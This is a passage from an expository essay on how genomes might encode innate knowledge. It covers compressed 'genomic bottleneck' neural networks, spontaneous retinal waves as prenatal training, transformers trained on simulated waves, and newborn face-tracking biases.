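Here E₀ is the large network's error before it learns anything itself, H is the amount of information in the genome, and γ sets how heavily H is weighted relative to E₀. In practice, Shuvaev and colleagues measured H by the number of parameters, chose a size for the small network and then minimised the error.

The digit recogniser shows how the savings arise. The large network has 784 inputs (one per pixel), 800 neurons in the middle and 10 outputs. It also has 810 biases, which are numbers that shift how easily a neuron responds:

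784 × 800 + 800 × 10 + 810 = 636,010 parameters

One version of the small network takes in two ten-digit labels and passes them through layers of 30 neurons and 10 neurons to a single output:

(20 × 30 + 30) + (30 × 10 + 10) + (10 + 1) = 951 parameters

The large network has two layers of weights, each generated by its own small network. A third network of 61 parameters generates the middle layer's biases, and the genome stores the last ten biases directly. The total is 1,973 parameters, a 322-fold compression.

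The table gives accuracies on images that the networks had not seen in training. Guessing would score 10 per cent on both tasks.

| Task | Compression | Accuracy before any learning | Accuracy of an uncompressed network after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

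When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated weights, the digit recogniser fell to chance, so its skill depended on how the weights were arranged. The photograph network had a head start, but from there it learned no faster than a network that began with random weights and had reached the same level through training.

The method also worked on tasks that involve action. In a video game about shooting down enemy ships, a network compressed about 3,500-fold played almost perfectly from the start. A simulated cheetah controlled by a network compressed 4.9-fold ran properly on its first attempt, while cheetahs controlled by uncompressed networks often learned to tumble or slide on their backs.

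These ratios are far below 580,000, but they should grow with the size of the network. A layer connecting two groups of 1,024 neurons has about a million weights, 1,100 times the 951 parameters of the small network above. Doubling both groups quadruples the weights, but each label needs only one more digit, so the small network grows by just 60 parameters and the ratio rises to about 4,100. However, a small network of that size might not generate useful weights for the bigger layer. In general, the smallest possible genome grows with the logarithm of the number of neurons.

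The simulation, however, gives every neuron a unique label from the outset. In an embryo, each cell would have to acquire its label from its position or ancestry, and the machinery for that takes up genome space that the simulation leaves out. The simulation also lets what the large network learns in one round directly rewrite its genome, which no animal can do. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but they argue that the overall effect resembles ordinary evolution, in which an ability to learn something quickly can gradually become inborn.

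Some of the compression also reflects unnecessary weights in the original network. Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, report that a network with 7,840 weights and no middle layer recognises 93 per cent of the digits after ordinary training. That network is only about four times the size of the 1,973-parameter genome.

Barabási and colleagues use a method that is closer to biology. In their model, X lists how active each gene is in each neuron, and O lists how strongly each pair of genes promotes a connection. The wiring is then

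W = X O Xᵀ

where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. Training changes the gene activity and the interactions, and never the weights directly. In one version, neurons sit on a sheet and each gene is most active around one spot, so three numbers describe where it is active (two for the position and one for the spread). A network with over 600,000 weights then scored above 80 per cent on the digits with a genome of about 160 numbers.

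That is roughly a 4,000-fold compression, but a generic mathematical method that uses random patterns in place of genes did about equally well on this network. So the result is better evidence that digit recognition requires little information than that gene-like rules are especially powerful.

Shuvaev and colleagues also tested whether a compressed genome helps with new tasks, which matters more for core knowledge. A genome trained on digits slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothing. But the photograph genome helped a network learn house numbers as much as copying all the trained weights did, with 92 times fewer parameters. The benefit came from the early layers, which detect simple features. The final layers, which had specialised in the original categories, made learning slower than starting from random weights. This fits Spelke's expectation that a very old inherited system will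 contain something like "plant" rather than "coconut".

### Networks that grow

The methods described so far use a formula to fill in all the weights at once, whereas brains grow from a few cells that divide, move and send out fibres. *MorphoNAS* (2025) simulates this kind of growth on a grid. One starting cell releases chemicals that spread and inhibit one another. Each cell divides or turns into a neuron depending only on the concentrations around it, and neurons then extend fibres along the chemical gradients. In one example, 200 steps on a 10-by-10 grid produced 10 neurons and 36 connections. The genome sets parameters such as how fast the chemicals spread, but doesn't specify any individual neuron.

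*Structure as Computation* (2026) simulates development from a single stem cell, using fixed rules based on gene activity in the mouse cortex without searching for better ones. The stem cell produced 5,000 cells, of which only 85 became mature neurons. The resulting circuit learned visual tasks quickly but still needed training, so this is evidence for an inherited readiness to learn rather than for inherited knowledge.

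*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets, 2026) describes 50,000 networks grown with the MorphoNAS system, each from a random genome of 54 numbers. The networks had to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 500 time steps. Without any learning or selection, 4.7 per cent were competent, meaning they averaged at least 200 steps, and 769 were close to perfect. Of 11,810 randomly wired networks with the same numbers of neurons and connections as the successful ones, only 0.56 per cent were competent. The growth rules therefore made competence about eight times as common, although the random networks also drew their weights from a different distribution, which may explain part of the difference.

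About one random genome in 65 produced one of the 769 near-perfect networks. Picking one out of 65 takes about six bits, so given these growth rules, a genome needs very little information to specify a network that can balance a pole.

Medvid and colleagues then let the connections change during the task, using Hebb's rule with an added term, λ, that makes weights decay:

Δw = η × x × y − λ × w

Learning barely helped the networks that had grown badly. Of the networks that averaged between 350 and 450 steps, 93 per cent improved, by an average of 61 steps, but only when the researchers picked the best settings for each network. A negative learning rate (η), which weakens connections between neurons that fire together, usually worked better than Hebb's original rule. Learning also helped when gravity suddenly doubled partway through.

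However, when the learning settings evolved along with the growth rules, the networks performed no better than networks that evolved without learning. On a harder task that changed partway through, the networks with learning did slightly worse and took about three times as long to evolve. The networks without learning evolved wiring that could handle the change. This may not hold for richer tasks, because balancing a pole on a cart leaves little to learn.

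### The genome as a generative model

*The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) argues that none of the usual comparisons of a genome to a blueprint, a program or a recipe works well. Each part of a blueprint matches a part of the building, but no stretch of DNA matches a part of the body. "Program" suggests explicit instructions that fix every detail, yet genetically identical animals in near-identical conditions still turn out differently. "Recipe" rightly leaves much of the outcome to physics and chemistry, but it is too vague to build a theory on.

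Mitchell and Cheney propose that the genome is a generative model, like the middle of an autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network with a narrow middle layer. Its first half, the encoder, compresses each training image into a few numbers, called latent variables, and its second half, the decoder, rebuilds an image from them. An autoencoder trained on horses can generate pictures of new horses, and none of its latent variables has to stand for a leg or a tail. Mitchell and Cheney compare evolution to the encoder, DNA to the latent variables and embryonic development to the decoder. In their view, the genes jointly shape the valleys of Waddington's landscape.

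If most genes affect many traits and most traits depend on many genes, looking for a gene for object permanence would be pointless. Yet breeders can change one trait without shifting the average of the others, because the variants they select can have the same effect on that trait while their effects on other traits cancel out. By the same logic, natural selection could sharpen an animal's sense of number without disturbing its sense of place, even if no gene were specific to either system.

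Mitchell and Cheney compare the genome to an autoencoder but don't claim that it literally is one. One difference is that an embryo has to build its own decoder as it develops, because each new type of cell reads the DNA differently. Their proposal is mainly about the form of the body, and it doesn't estimate how much knowledge a genome could hold.

### Would object permanence fit?

None of these demonstrations involves object permanence. The closest, *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026), uses tasks that require memory. In one, a network receives a string of ones and zeros and must report whether the latest digit matches the one it saw a given number of steps earlier. The network is a chain of modules with 20 to 80 neurons each, all with the same internal wiring. A small genomic network generates the links from one module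 to the next.

Networks of this kind remembered digits for up to 40 steps. When researchers train the links directly, the number of parameters grows with the length of the memory and with the square of the module size. With the genomic network, the number hardly changed as the memory got longer. The links it generated were much more alike from module to module, with average correlations of 0.67 to 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 after direct training. In networks with small modules, the generated links were also more robust to random noise than directly trained ones.

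Object permanence requires more than remembering a hidden digit that stays still, because objects can move while out of sight. Hamidi and colleagues' network also had to learn its output connections through ordinary training, so it could not do the task at "birth".

Researchers could directly test whether the expectation that hidden objects persist can pass through a genomic bottleneck. They could take a network that has learned to predict what happens when objects pass behind screens, compress it with Shuvaev and colleagues' method, and generate a new network from the compressed version. Before the new network learned anything, they could show it unfamiliar objects and screens. The expectation would have passed through the bottleneck if the network's prediction errors were larger when a hidden object vanished than when it reappeared, and if shuffling the weights removed this difference.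 The size of the smallest genome that worked would give an upper limit on the information needed to specify the expectation in that system. A real genome might need less if it encoded a source of practice for the circuit instead of the finished wiring.

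## Learning before birth from activity the brain makes itself

A genome could encode a source of practice in place of finished wiring. It would work like this:

1. Genes build a simple circuit that fires in patterns without any input from the senses.
2. The patterns reach later circuits, whose connections change according to a general learning rule.
3. When the eyes open, the world takes over as the source of patterns, and the same rule goes on adjusting the same connections.

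Albert, Schnabel and Field (2008), in *Innate Visual Learning through Spontaneous Activity Patterns*, call this "innate learning". An animal needs the learning rule for later life anyway, so the only extra thing it has to inherit is the pattern generator. But innate learning prepares the animal for the world only if the generated patterns resemble the world in the features the rule responds to.

### Waves in the retina

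The best-studied patterns of this kind are retinal waves. Before the eyes can see, a cell in the retina fires a burst, nearby cells join in, and a patch of activity spreads slowly across the retina and dies away. In ferrets, each cell's burst typically lasts about a second, the wave travels a little under a fifth of a millimetre a second, and about two minutes pass before the next wave reaches the same spot (Behpour, Field and Albert, 2021, *On the Role of LGN/V1 Spontaneous Activity as an Innate Learning Pattern*). Researchers have also recorded waves in chicks, turtles, mice, cats and primates.

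In mice the waves come in three stages, according to *A toolbox for navigating and analyzing the spatiotemporal properties of retinal waves*. The earliest begin a few days before birth and are diffuse. From birth to about the tenth day, broad, slow waves cross the retina roughly once a minute. They depend on acetylcholine, a chemical signal between retinal cells called starburst amacrine cells. After that a different chemical, glutamate, drives faster waves, in which the cells that respond to light coming on become active before those that respond to light going off. Mice are so immature at birth that most of the waves happen afterwards, before the eyes open at about two weeks. In primates the equivalent period falls in the womb.

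*An Evolutionarily Conserved Mechanism for Activity-Dependent Visual Circuit Development* describes recordings from living mice in which waves in the retina set off matching waves in the brain's superior colliculus.

### Any firing, or this firing?

The visual system develops badly without the waves, but that alone doesn't show that animals learn from them. The firing might be permissive, meaning that cells need it to grow, as they need oxygen, or instructive, meaning that its pattern determines which connections form. To find out which, researchers have to change the pattern of firing without changing the amount.

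Hebb's rule with decay shows what instruction would look like. In the same symbols as before, a connection stops changing, on average, when

w = (η / λ) × average of (x × y)

Each connection's strength ends up proportional to how often its two cells fire together. A wave of activity in the retina makes neighbouring cells fire at almost the same moment. If several neighbouring axons (the long fibres that carry signals to other cells) together make a target cell fire, their connections to it grow stronger. A stray axon from another part of the retina usually fires at a different time, so its connection weakens. This produces a map in which neighbouring points on the retina connect to neighbouring points in the brain.

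Matsumoto, Barson and colleagues (2024), in *Hebbian instruction of axonal connectivity by endogenous correlated spontaneous activity*, tracked how the branches of retinal axons changed with spontaneous activity in mouse pups eight or nine days old. They made a few retinal axons glow and imaged the branches of one axon in the superior colliculus twice, two hours apart. In between, they recorded that axon's firing and the waves passing through its neighbours. New branches sprouted where the axon's firing matched the local waves best (an average correlation of 0.42), and branches disappeared where the match was worst (0.26). The match was intermediate for branches that remained (0.34).

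Matsumoto and colleagues then interfered with the process in three ways. In one, they removed part of the acetylcholine receptor from a few retinal cells, so that these cells mostly did not take part in the waves while the rest of the retina behaved normally. The affected axons added and lost branches at random and spread over about 60 per cent more area. Because the cells had almost stopped firing, this test doesn't show whether the change came from the pattern of firing or the amount of it.

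The other two experiments give better evidence. Mice with a mutation in a gene called FRMD7 have waves of normal size and frequency, but fewer of them travel in one direction. In these mice, the axons' branches spread less widely along the axis on which the altered waves had become less correlated. Finally, the researchers blocked NMDA receptors, which detect when the cells on both sides of a synapse are active together. The waves continued and the axons fired as often as before, but branches formed and disappeared regardless of the correlations.

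Together, these experiments are strong evidence that the pattern instructs the wiring. However, the main comparisons involved only about four to seven animals per group, and the axons had already refined normally for a week before the recordings began. The experiments also show only how the pattern affects where an axon's branches sit, not how it affects what a cell detects, let alone what an animal expects.

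Chemical labels on the cells guide axons to roughly the right area before the waves help build the map. Tsigankov and Koulakov (2010), in *Sperry versus Hebb*, modelled mutant mice with conflicting labels and argued that Hebbian learning can help restore the map's order. Arroyo and Feller (2016), in *Spatiotemporal Features of Retinal Waves Instruct the Wiring of the Visual Circuitry*, review evidence that particular features of the waves also help sort the two eyes' axons into separate territories.

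### Waves that resemble running forward

When a mouse runs forward, the image of its surroundings moves across its retinas from the temple side to the nose side. In 2021 Xinxin Ge and colleagues reported that, for a few days before mouse pups open their eyes, their retinal waves tend to travel in the same direction. When the researchers disrupted the direction of the waves over a long period, cells in the superior colliculus developed altered responses to moving things.

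This streaming, called optic flow, is the cue that animals on the visual cliff used to judge depth. Spelke based her suggestion that such activity prepares depth perception on the finding by Ge and colleagues, though she describes the mice as fetal when they were newborn pups. Teh, Sibille and colleagues (2023), in *Retinal waves align the concentric orientation map in mouse superior colliculus*, built a model in which the favoured direction of the late waves arranges the colliculus's edge-detecting cells in rings around the centre of vision. The model's assumptions are less certain than the link between waves and maps. *Glutamatergic Retinal Waves*, a 2016 review, noted that researchers had not yet clearly shown how the late waves travel onward through the visual system.

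Ge and colleagues also found that the waves get their direction from the same retinal circuit that detects the direction of motion in adults. So the circuit that provides the brain's early training on motion already has some of the wiring for detecting it. Researchers have therefore asked whether the retina's own direction detectors need the waves to develop, and their findings conflict.

*The influence of spontaneous and visual activity* reports on mice that lack the acetylcholine receptor and therefore the waves of the first week. Their retinal cells responded to motion but had almost lost their selectivity for horizontal directions. Mice raised without visual experience had normal selectivity, so it depends on the early waves rather than on light. The later waves in the mutant mice still had their usual directional bias, so a shortage of waves resembling forward motion can't explain the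 loss. The study did not identify the mechanism. In *Activity-dependent development of synaptic circuits mediates direction selectivity in an axis-specific manner*, Bistrong, Somaiya and colleagues (2025) found that such mice also lack the reflex that steadies the eyes when a scene slides sideways, though they keep the reflex for vertical motion.

In rats, by contrast, *Direction-Selective Circuitry in Rat Retina* (Sun, Han and He, 2011) reports that the direction-detecting circuit developed normally even when drugs blocked the relevant signals for over two weeks from birth. Sun, Han and He concluded that genes alone can specify the circuit. But the drugs may have come too late, since the rats had already had whatever waves occur before birth, whereas the mutant mice lacked the receptor from conception. Still, the vertical detectors in the mutant mice formed without the early waves, so some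 of this circuitry seems not to need them.

### What a general learner can get from a wave

Computer models can answer a different question, namely how much a learning rule could extract from waves if nothing else got in the way.

Albert and colleagues generated wave-like patterns with a recipe that has only three settings. Cells sit on a grid, and a fraction p of them can pass activity on. Such a cell becomes active if at least t cells within a distance r are active. When p is low, activity dies out in small patches, and when it is high, activity floods the grid. Near the boundary between the two, patches of every size appear, which is also true of shapes in natural scenes. With r at 3 and t at 5, for example, the boundary lies at about p = 0.48. (Real waves aren't exactly at the boundary, though in some species they come close.)

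They then cut the patterns into small squares and applied independent component analysis, which looks for filters whose outputs are as independent of one another as possible. Applied to photographs of rocks and trees, it produces filters that each respond to a short edge at a particular angle and place. Many cells in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process sight, respond in the same way. The wave-like patterns produced the same kind of filter.

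Random noise didn't produce edge detectors, even when neighbouring points tended to match in brightness as they do in photographs. An edge is a relation among many points at once, so matching points two at a time can't capture it. Photographs and waves both still have edges after researchers largely remove those pairwise matches. Simple forms of Hebb's rule depend on how pairs of cells fire together, so they may be enough to refine a map but not to produce edge detectors, although Albert and colleagues note that more elaborate Hebbian networks can do so.

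Dähne, Wilbert and Wiskott (2014), in *Slow Feature Analysis on Retinal Waves Leads to V1 Complex Cells*, used the movement of the waves and not just their shapes. Their method looks for outputs that change as slowly as possible over time. For an output y, it minimises

the average of (dy/dt)²

while keeping the average of y at 0 and the average of y² at 1. Without these conditions, the method could pick an output that never changes and so carries no information.

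As the front of a wave crosses a small region, a detector for an edge at one exact spot switches on and off quickly. A detector for an edge at that angle anywhere in the region stays on longer, so the method favours it. Cells that behave like this, called complex cells, are common in the visual cortex. Some of the learned units managed it with pairs of striped filters, one shifted by a quarter of a cycle from the other. If the stripes in an image slide along by an amount φ, the two filters respond in proportion to sin φ and cos φ, and the sum of their squares stays the same:

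sin² φ + cos² φ = 1

The training data were equivalent to 72 hours of simulated waves. A physiologist would have classified 45 of the 50 slowest units as complex cells, although many were more sharply tuned to angle than cells in real animals. Dähne and colleagues say their algorithm isn't meant as a realistic account of how neurons learn.

A model by Crodelle and Dai (2025), in *Uncovering potential effects of spontaneous waves on synaptic development*, is closer to biology. Each synapse changes according to the timing of spikes in the cells it joins. Slow, early waves pruned the inputs of 1,024 simulated cortical cells until each cell responded to a smaller area, and late waves could then make cells selective for angle. Faster waves left smaller areas and wider waves left larger ones. The outcome of the early pruning strongly affected whether cells later became selective for angle.

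Ligeralde, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised learning on spontaneous retinal activity leads to efficient neural representation geometry*, asked whether training on retinal waves helps a network process real images. They trained one image network on about 60,000 frames of waves filmed in four mouse retinas, and others on simulated waves. The networks learned to represent consecutive frames similarly and frames from different waves differently. The researchers then froze each network and trained only a final layer to label photographs.

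Training on waves helped networks most at recognising a picture after it had shifted sideways or up and down, and only slightly at sorting photographs into categories. Networks trained on the same frames in random order did worse on the shifted pictures than networks with no training at all. *ReWaRD* reports a larger benefit, with networks trained on simulated waves gaining about as much as networks pretrained with a leading method.

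All these image networks were convolutional, meaning they reuse one set of weights across the picture, so the waves added to a prior that was already built in.

### Transformers in a simulated womb

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers Self-Organize Like Newborn Visual Systems When Trained in Prenatal Worlds*, tried to remove that head start by using transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and lets any patch exchange information with any other from the first layer onward, instead of beginning with units that each look at a small neighbourhood. Their networks had four, five or six layers and 23 to 36 million weights.

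The training images came from a simulator of retinal waves with its settings adjusted to match chicks. Each network processed up to 160,000 images in their original order, 100 times. It turned each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the image. Training aimed to make the embeddings of three successive images, covering 300 milliseconds, similar to one another and different from those of other images.

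A common way to write an objective of this kind, called a contrastive loss, is

loss(i) = −log [ exp(s(i, j) / T) / Σ exp(s(i, k) / T) ]

Here i is an image, j is another from the same 300 milliseconds, and s measures how similar two embeddings are. The sum runs over every image k in the batch except i. The constant T sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose the batch has only two images besides i and j, and T is 0.5. If all three candidates are equally similar to i, the loss is log 3, or about 1.1. If j has a similarity of 0.9 to i and the others 0.1, the loss drops to about 0.34. Training lowers the loss without using any labels.

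Pandey and colleagues then looked for three features that neuroscientists have found in newborn visual systems:

- **Sensitivity to edges in early layers.** They showed the network lines at ten angles and checked whether lines at similar angles got similar embeddings. The trained networks did this, mainly in the early layers. Untrained ones did not.
- **Sensitivity to shape in later layers.** They showed it 16 objects, made by combining four shapes with four colours. Untrained networks grouped the objects by colour and trained ones grouped them by shape.
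- **Growing receptive fields.** A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that affects it. In trained networks the receptive fields grew from layer to layer, and in untrained ones they hardly did.

All three features became stronger with more training images. When the researchers shuffled the order of the images after each pass, none of the three appeared. The shuffled networks had the same images and learning objective, so the smooth motion of the waves must have made the difference. An objective based on timing needs the images in order, but still images of waves may also contain something to learn, since Albert and colleagues got edge detectors from patterns that don't move.

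The result on shape is weaker than it sounds. Waves carry no information about colour, so training a network only on them does little to make it represent colour. Without colour, shape is the main feature left to group by. The wave settings came from chicks, while much of the evidence about newborn visual systems comes from mammals. Transformers also learn by backpropagation, which requires information that may not be available at a synapse.

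Pandey and colleagues also say that earlier models of this kind trained on still images and didn't learn from timing. They overlook the films used by Ligeralde and colleagues and the slow features used by Dähne and colleagues. Their model is new because a whole hierarchy of layers took shape in a network that wasn't convolutional.

### Whether genes drop out of the story

Pandey and colleagues interpret these results in light of an old dispute between what they call instructional theories, in which genes specify how the visual system is organised, and selectional theories, in which genes produce a flexible brain that organises itself to fit what it experiences before birth. (Confusingly, neuroscientists who call waves "instructive" are giving evidence for the selectional view.) Pandey and colleagues side with the selectional theories, concluding that the organisation of a newborn's visual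 system can emerge without genes to guide it and that there is no need to give genes a central role.

The simulation doesn't show this, because it includes a good deal that an animal would have to inherit. The wave simulator, from Godfrey and Swindale's *Retinal Wave Behavior through Activity-Dependent Refractory Periods* (2007), assumes that amacrine cells fire spontaneously, that they connect only to nearby cells, and that a cell becomes less responsive after it has received a lot of input. Its settings for wave frequency, recovery period and other properties have different values for chicks, ferrets, mice, rabbits and turtles. Those values differ because the species' retinas differ, and genes are the obvious reason the retinas do.

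The learning objective and the 300-millisecond window are also inherited. Shuffling the order of the images removed the whole result, which shows how much depends on the match between them. Even cutting the picture into patches assumes that neighbouring points belong together. Dähne and colleagues said that genes would have to store the learning objective and the mechanism that generates the input, while the wiring could follow from the two.

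When researchers changed a single gene, FRMD7, in mice, the waves of activity changed direction and the axons grew into a different shape. In that sense, genes guide the wiring through activity.

The remaining claim is still interesting because describing the simulator takes far fewer bits than describing the network. The simulator has perhaps a dozen settings, or about 100 bits at eight bits each. The smallest transformer has 23 million weights, or 184 million bits at the same precision. Genes wouldn't have to specify individual edge detectors, or edges at all. But this shows only that waves could organise a visual system. Finding out whether they do so in a developing animal takes experiments like those on the axons.

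Pandey and colleagues present Spelke as a representative of the instructional side, but her own guess is that core knowledge grows through practice before birth.

### Could a brain rehearse solid objects?

Spelke bases her guess on the waves. If subcortical activity can simulate the flow of a scene before an animal sees one, she suggests, other subcortical activity might simulate solid bodies that move continuously and interact, and so prepare an infant for its first encounters with objects. One clue is that newborns saw the jumping rod as one object, since she regards a response to that kind of motion as a sign of processing in the superior colliculus. She cites no recording of such activity.

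Retinal waves would be poor practice for perceiving objects. Like objects, they move along unbroken paths, but Behpour and colleagues describe them as shapes that expand, distort and dissipate, which objects generally don't do. Collisions would be even more misleading. In Godfrey and Swindale's simulator, cells that have just been very active become harder to excite, so when two waves meet, neither can easily enter the area the other has just crossed, and both tend to stop there. A learner trained only on waves might come to expect things to disappear when they touch.

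So what would a generator need in order to produce useful practice? Imagine a sheet of cells in which each cell excites its close neighbours and inhibits those a little farther away. Activity in such a sheet can form a compact bump that holds itself together. Three additions would turn bumps into rough stand-ins for objects:

- Something makes each bump drift steadily across the sheet.
- Bumps that come close push each other away instead of merging.
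- At times, part of the sheet stops sending its signals onward, while any bump inside it keeps moving. To the circuit that receives the signals, the bump has gone behind a screen.

The last addition matters most because a learner can discover that hidden things persist only if something does persist while it is out of view. The generator therefore has to keep track of the hidden bump, so it already has a simple form of object permanence. Learning would only copy this principle from a small circuit to a larger one.

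Whether that saves the genome any space depends on the lengths of some descriptions. Let G be the number of bits needed to describe the generator, R the bits for the learning rule and the untrained circuit, and W the bits needed to specify the finished circuit directly. Inheriting practice takes less space when

G + R < W

An animal needs R anyway in order to learn after birth, so the extra cost is only G. In a wiring table by cell type, at eight bits per entry, a generator with 10 types would take 10 × 10 × 8 = 800 bits, and a finished circuit that needed 300 types would take 300 × 300 × 8 = 720,000 bits. (These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

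However, "Build this generator, then apply this rule to this untrained circuit" is itself a description of how to make the finished circuit. The shortest possible description of a circuit that does the job therefore can't be longer than G + R, plus a few bits to join the parts. This means a recipe that uses practice can't be shorter than the best compression of the wiring, only shorter than the other descriptions an embryo could carry out, such as a table of cell types. The biological question is which short recipes cells can follow. The axon experiments show that spontaneous firing combined with a local learning rule is one of them.

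If the generator is that simple, evolution could instead have connected the eyes to it, so that it tracks objects directly without training. Practice would still help if a larger circuit, such as the cortex, had to learn the same principles in a form that works for many shapes, speeds and distances. Spelke doesn't specify which circuit needs the practice, but anyone testing her suggestion would have to.

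The existing models couldn't benefit from such a generator. The networks trained by Albert, Dähne, Ligeralde and Pandey and their colleagues process one image, or part of one, at a time. They have no memory, so they can't represent a ball that is missing from the current image. Pandey and colleagues' objective would even work against learning that objects persist. A ball that spends two seconds behind a screen is out of sight for far longer than 300 milliseconds, so training would push apart the network's representations of the images from before and after.

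A fairer test would use a network with memory that learns to predict what comes next. Researchers could train it only on drifting bumps and temporary blind spots. Before it saw any real video, they could give it the same test as a network that has come through a genomic bottleneck, comparing its prediction errors when a hidden toy vanishes and when it reappears. If the network passed and networks trained on ordinary waves failed, Spelke's idea would at least be workable. The network would also have to apply what it learned from bumps to toys that look nothing like them. That may be hard, judging by the modest gains Ligeralde and colleagues found when they moved from waves to photographs.

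### Beyond edges and flow

Other parts of the nervous system, including the inner ear, the spinal cord and the hippocampus, also fire on their own before they have much to respond to. Even in the visual system, retinal waves can't explain all early development. Behpour and colleagues point out that within days of birth, monkeys have nearly as many cells sensitive to the small differences between the two eyes' views, which signal depth, as adults do. Waves in the two eyes are independent of each other, so they can help to separate the eyes' connections but can't train cells to match the two views. Activity in the thalamus, the relay between the eyes and the cortex, does coincide across the two eyes, but only when the thalamus receives feedback from the cortex. Behpour and colleagues think this activity is more likely to train the cells, though researchers know much less about it than about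 retinal waves.

Fetuses and newborn animals also get practice from twitching in their sleep. Each twitch moves a small part of the body and produces touch in a particular place. In 2003 Per Petersson and colleagues showed in a simulation that a correlation-based learning rule could use these pairings of movement and touch to wire the reflex that pulls skin away from something harmful. When they changed the touch that followed twitches in young rats, the reflex changed as their model predicted. This practice teaches the animal about the layout of its own body, but the body is a solid object, and the feedback comes from real physics, so no brain circuit has to simulate it.

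Activity in the hippocampus, a structure animals use to find their way, comes closest to a rehearsal of places. Its place cells, which mark locations, fire in sequence when an animal runs along a track. In a 2019 study, Usman Farooq and George Dragoi recorded from the hippocampus of rat pups, starting on the first day after their eyes opened. During the third week after birth, groups of cells increasingly fired in orderly, track-like sequences, no matter how little the pups had navigated. Sequences that replayed a particular recent run appeared only in the fourth week. Spelke cites this work as evidence that inexperienced animals simulate routes unconsciously.

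It supports her on one point, since the ability to produce ordered sequences seems to come before the runs that the sequences later represent. But the sequences took shape over days when the pups were already seeing and crawling around the nest. An ordered sequence also isn't a map, because it needn't represent the distance to a wall or the direction of a corner, which disoriented rats and toddlers use.

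Organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells, receive no sensory input. In 2025 Tjitse van der Molen and colleagues reported that human and mouse organoids spontaneously produce structured firing sequences. Slices of newborn mouse cortex did too, but cells that the researchers had separated and regrown in a dish did not. Some of the order must therefore come from the way brain tissue assembles itself. Researchers can't tell from an organoid what a sequence represents, because the organoid has no eyes, limbs or surroundings for its firing to match.

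Flow is different, because researchers can compare the direction of the waves with the motion that a running mouse will later see. A recording that supported Spelke's suggestion would have to allow the same comparison for objects. It would show compact patches of activity in the superior colliculus that keep their size as they move, persist across gaps and don't pass through one another. Researchers can look for such patches in mouse pups, because until about the tenth day after birth the cortex has not grown over the colliculus and a microscope can reach it. Matsumoto and colleagues recorded during that period.

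## Inborn attention biases and teaching signals

A baby sees far more than it can learn from, and much of what it sees has little to do with people, hands or solid objects. A small inherited circuit could pick out the useful part. The circuit would only have to be right often enough to give a much larger learning system good examples, and it wouldn't have to contain the knowledge that the baby ends up with.

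One way to do this is to turn the baby's eyes toward certain things, which changes the mix of data. Suppose faces make up 5 per cent of a baby's surroundings, and an inborn bias makes the baby five times as likely to look at a face as at anything else. (The numbers are invented.) Faces then make up

(0.05 × 5) / (0.05 × 5 + 0.95) ≈ 21 per cent

of what the baby looks at. The circuit could also send the learner a teaching signal whenever a certain kind of thing is present, which would mark those examples as belonging together. Either way, the learner has to suit the data it gets. Halpern and Lotem (2021), in *The brain as a probabilistic transducer*, make this central to their model of the brain, in which evolution jointly adjusts what data come in and how the network learns from them.

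### How a chick comes to follow its mother

In the laboratory, a newly hatched chick will imprint on almost any conspicuous moving object bigger than a matchbox, such as a red box or a blue ball, but in the wild chicks invariably imprint on their mother. *The two-process theory of face processing* (Johnson, Senju and Tomalski, 2014) describes how the neuroscientist Gabriel Horn and his collaborators worked out the reason for this difference.

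Chicks need a particular area of the forebrain to imprint. When Horn's group damaged that area, chicks exposed to a rotating red box showed little preference for it, but chicks exposed to a stuffed hen still mostly preferred the hen. Something outside that area was therefore drawing them to the hen.

Mark Johnson and Horn gave chicks raised in the dark a choice between a stuffed hen and patterns made by cutting up and jumbling a hen's pelt. The chicks were drawn to the features of the head and neck in their correct arrangement, but the head of another kind of bird attracted them just as well. Morton and Johnson (1991), in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, add that this bias requires no visual experience but does require the chick to move about at some point between 12 and 36 hours after hatching.

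A chick has a crude bias toward anything with a bird's head, and a separate system that learns what a particular object looks like. The bias doesn't distinguish hens from ducks, but this rarely matters because few chicks hatch under a duck. Chicks that already show the bias can still learn to prefer a box, so the bias doesn't block other information from reaching the learning system. Johnson and colleagues think the bias only turns the chick toward the hen, and the chick learns about her because she is what it sees.

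Imprinting is the clearest case of an inborn bias guiding learning because researchers can separate the bias from the learning. A chick with damage to the forebrain area involved in imprinting loses what it has learned about an object but keeps its bias toward hens.

### Conspec and Conlern

In 1975 Carolyn Goren, Merrill Sarty and Paul Wu reported that newborns with a median age of nine minutes turned farther to follow a drawing of a face than to follow a scrambled face or a blank outline. Psychologists largely ignored the finding. It implied that babies are born with some knowledge of faces, and other experiments had found no preference for faces at one month.

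John Morton, Johnson and their collaborators repeated the experiment with 24 babies whose average age was 37 minutes. An experimenter who didn't know which pattern she was holding moved it slowly in an arc over the baby's head. On average, the babies' eyes followed the face for 48 degrees, the scrambled face for 40 and the blank outline for 21.

They then gave older infants two tests. In the tracking test, the infant sat on an adult's lap in a chair that slowly turned away from a projected pattern, and had to turn its head to keep the pattern in view. In the looking test, the infant faced a still pattern until it looked away.

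| Age | Follows a face farther than other patterns | Looks longer at a still face than at other patterns |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Yes | Not tested |
| About 5 weeks | Yes, though apparently only up to 30 days | No |
| About 10 weeks | No | Yes |
| About 19 weeks | No | No, looks less at the face |

A single ability that grew steadily would not produce this pattern. One test being more sensitive than the other can't explain it either, because each detects a preference at an age when the other doesn't.

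Morton and Johnson therefore proposed two mechanisms. Conspec (from "conspecific", a member of the same species) specifies how the parts of a face are arranged, perhaps as no more than three dark blobs where the eyes and mouth should be, and turns the baby toward anything that fits. Conlern learns what faces look like from seeing them, and may be no different from the system that learns about other things. Morton and Johnson place Conspec in subcortical structures such as the superior colliculus, and Conlern in the cortex. They suggest that in the second or third month the cortex takes control of where the baby looks and suppresses the subcortical response, so the early preference fades as the cortical one appears.

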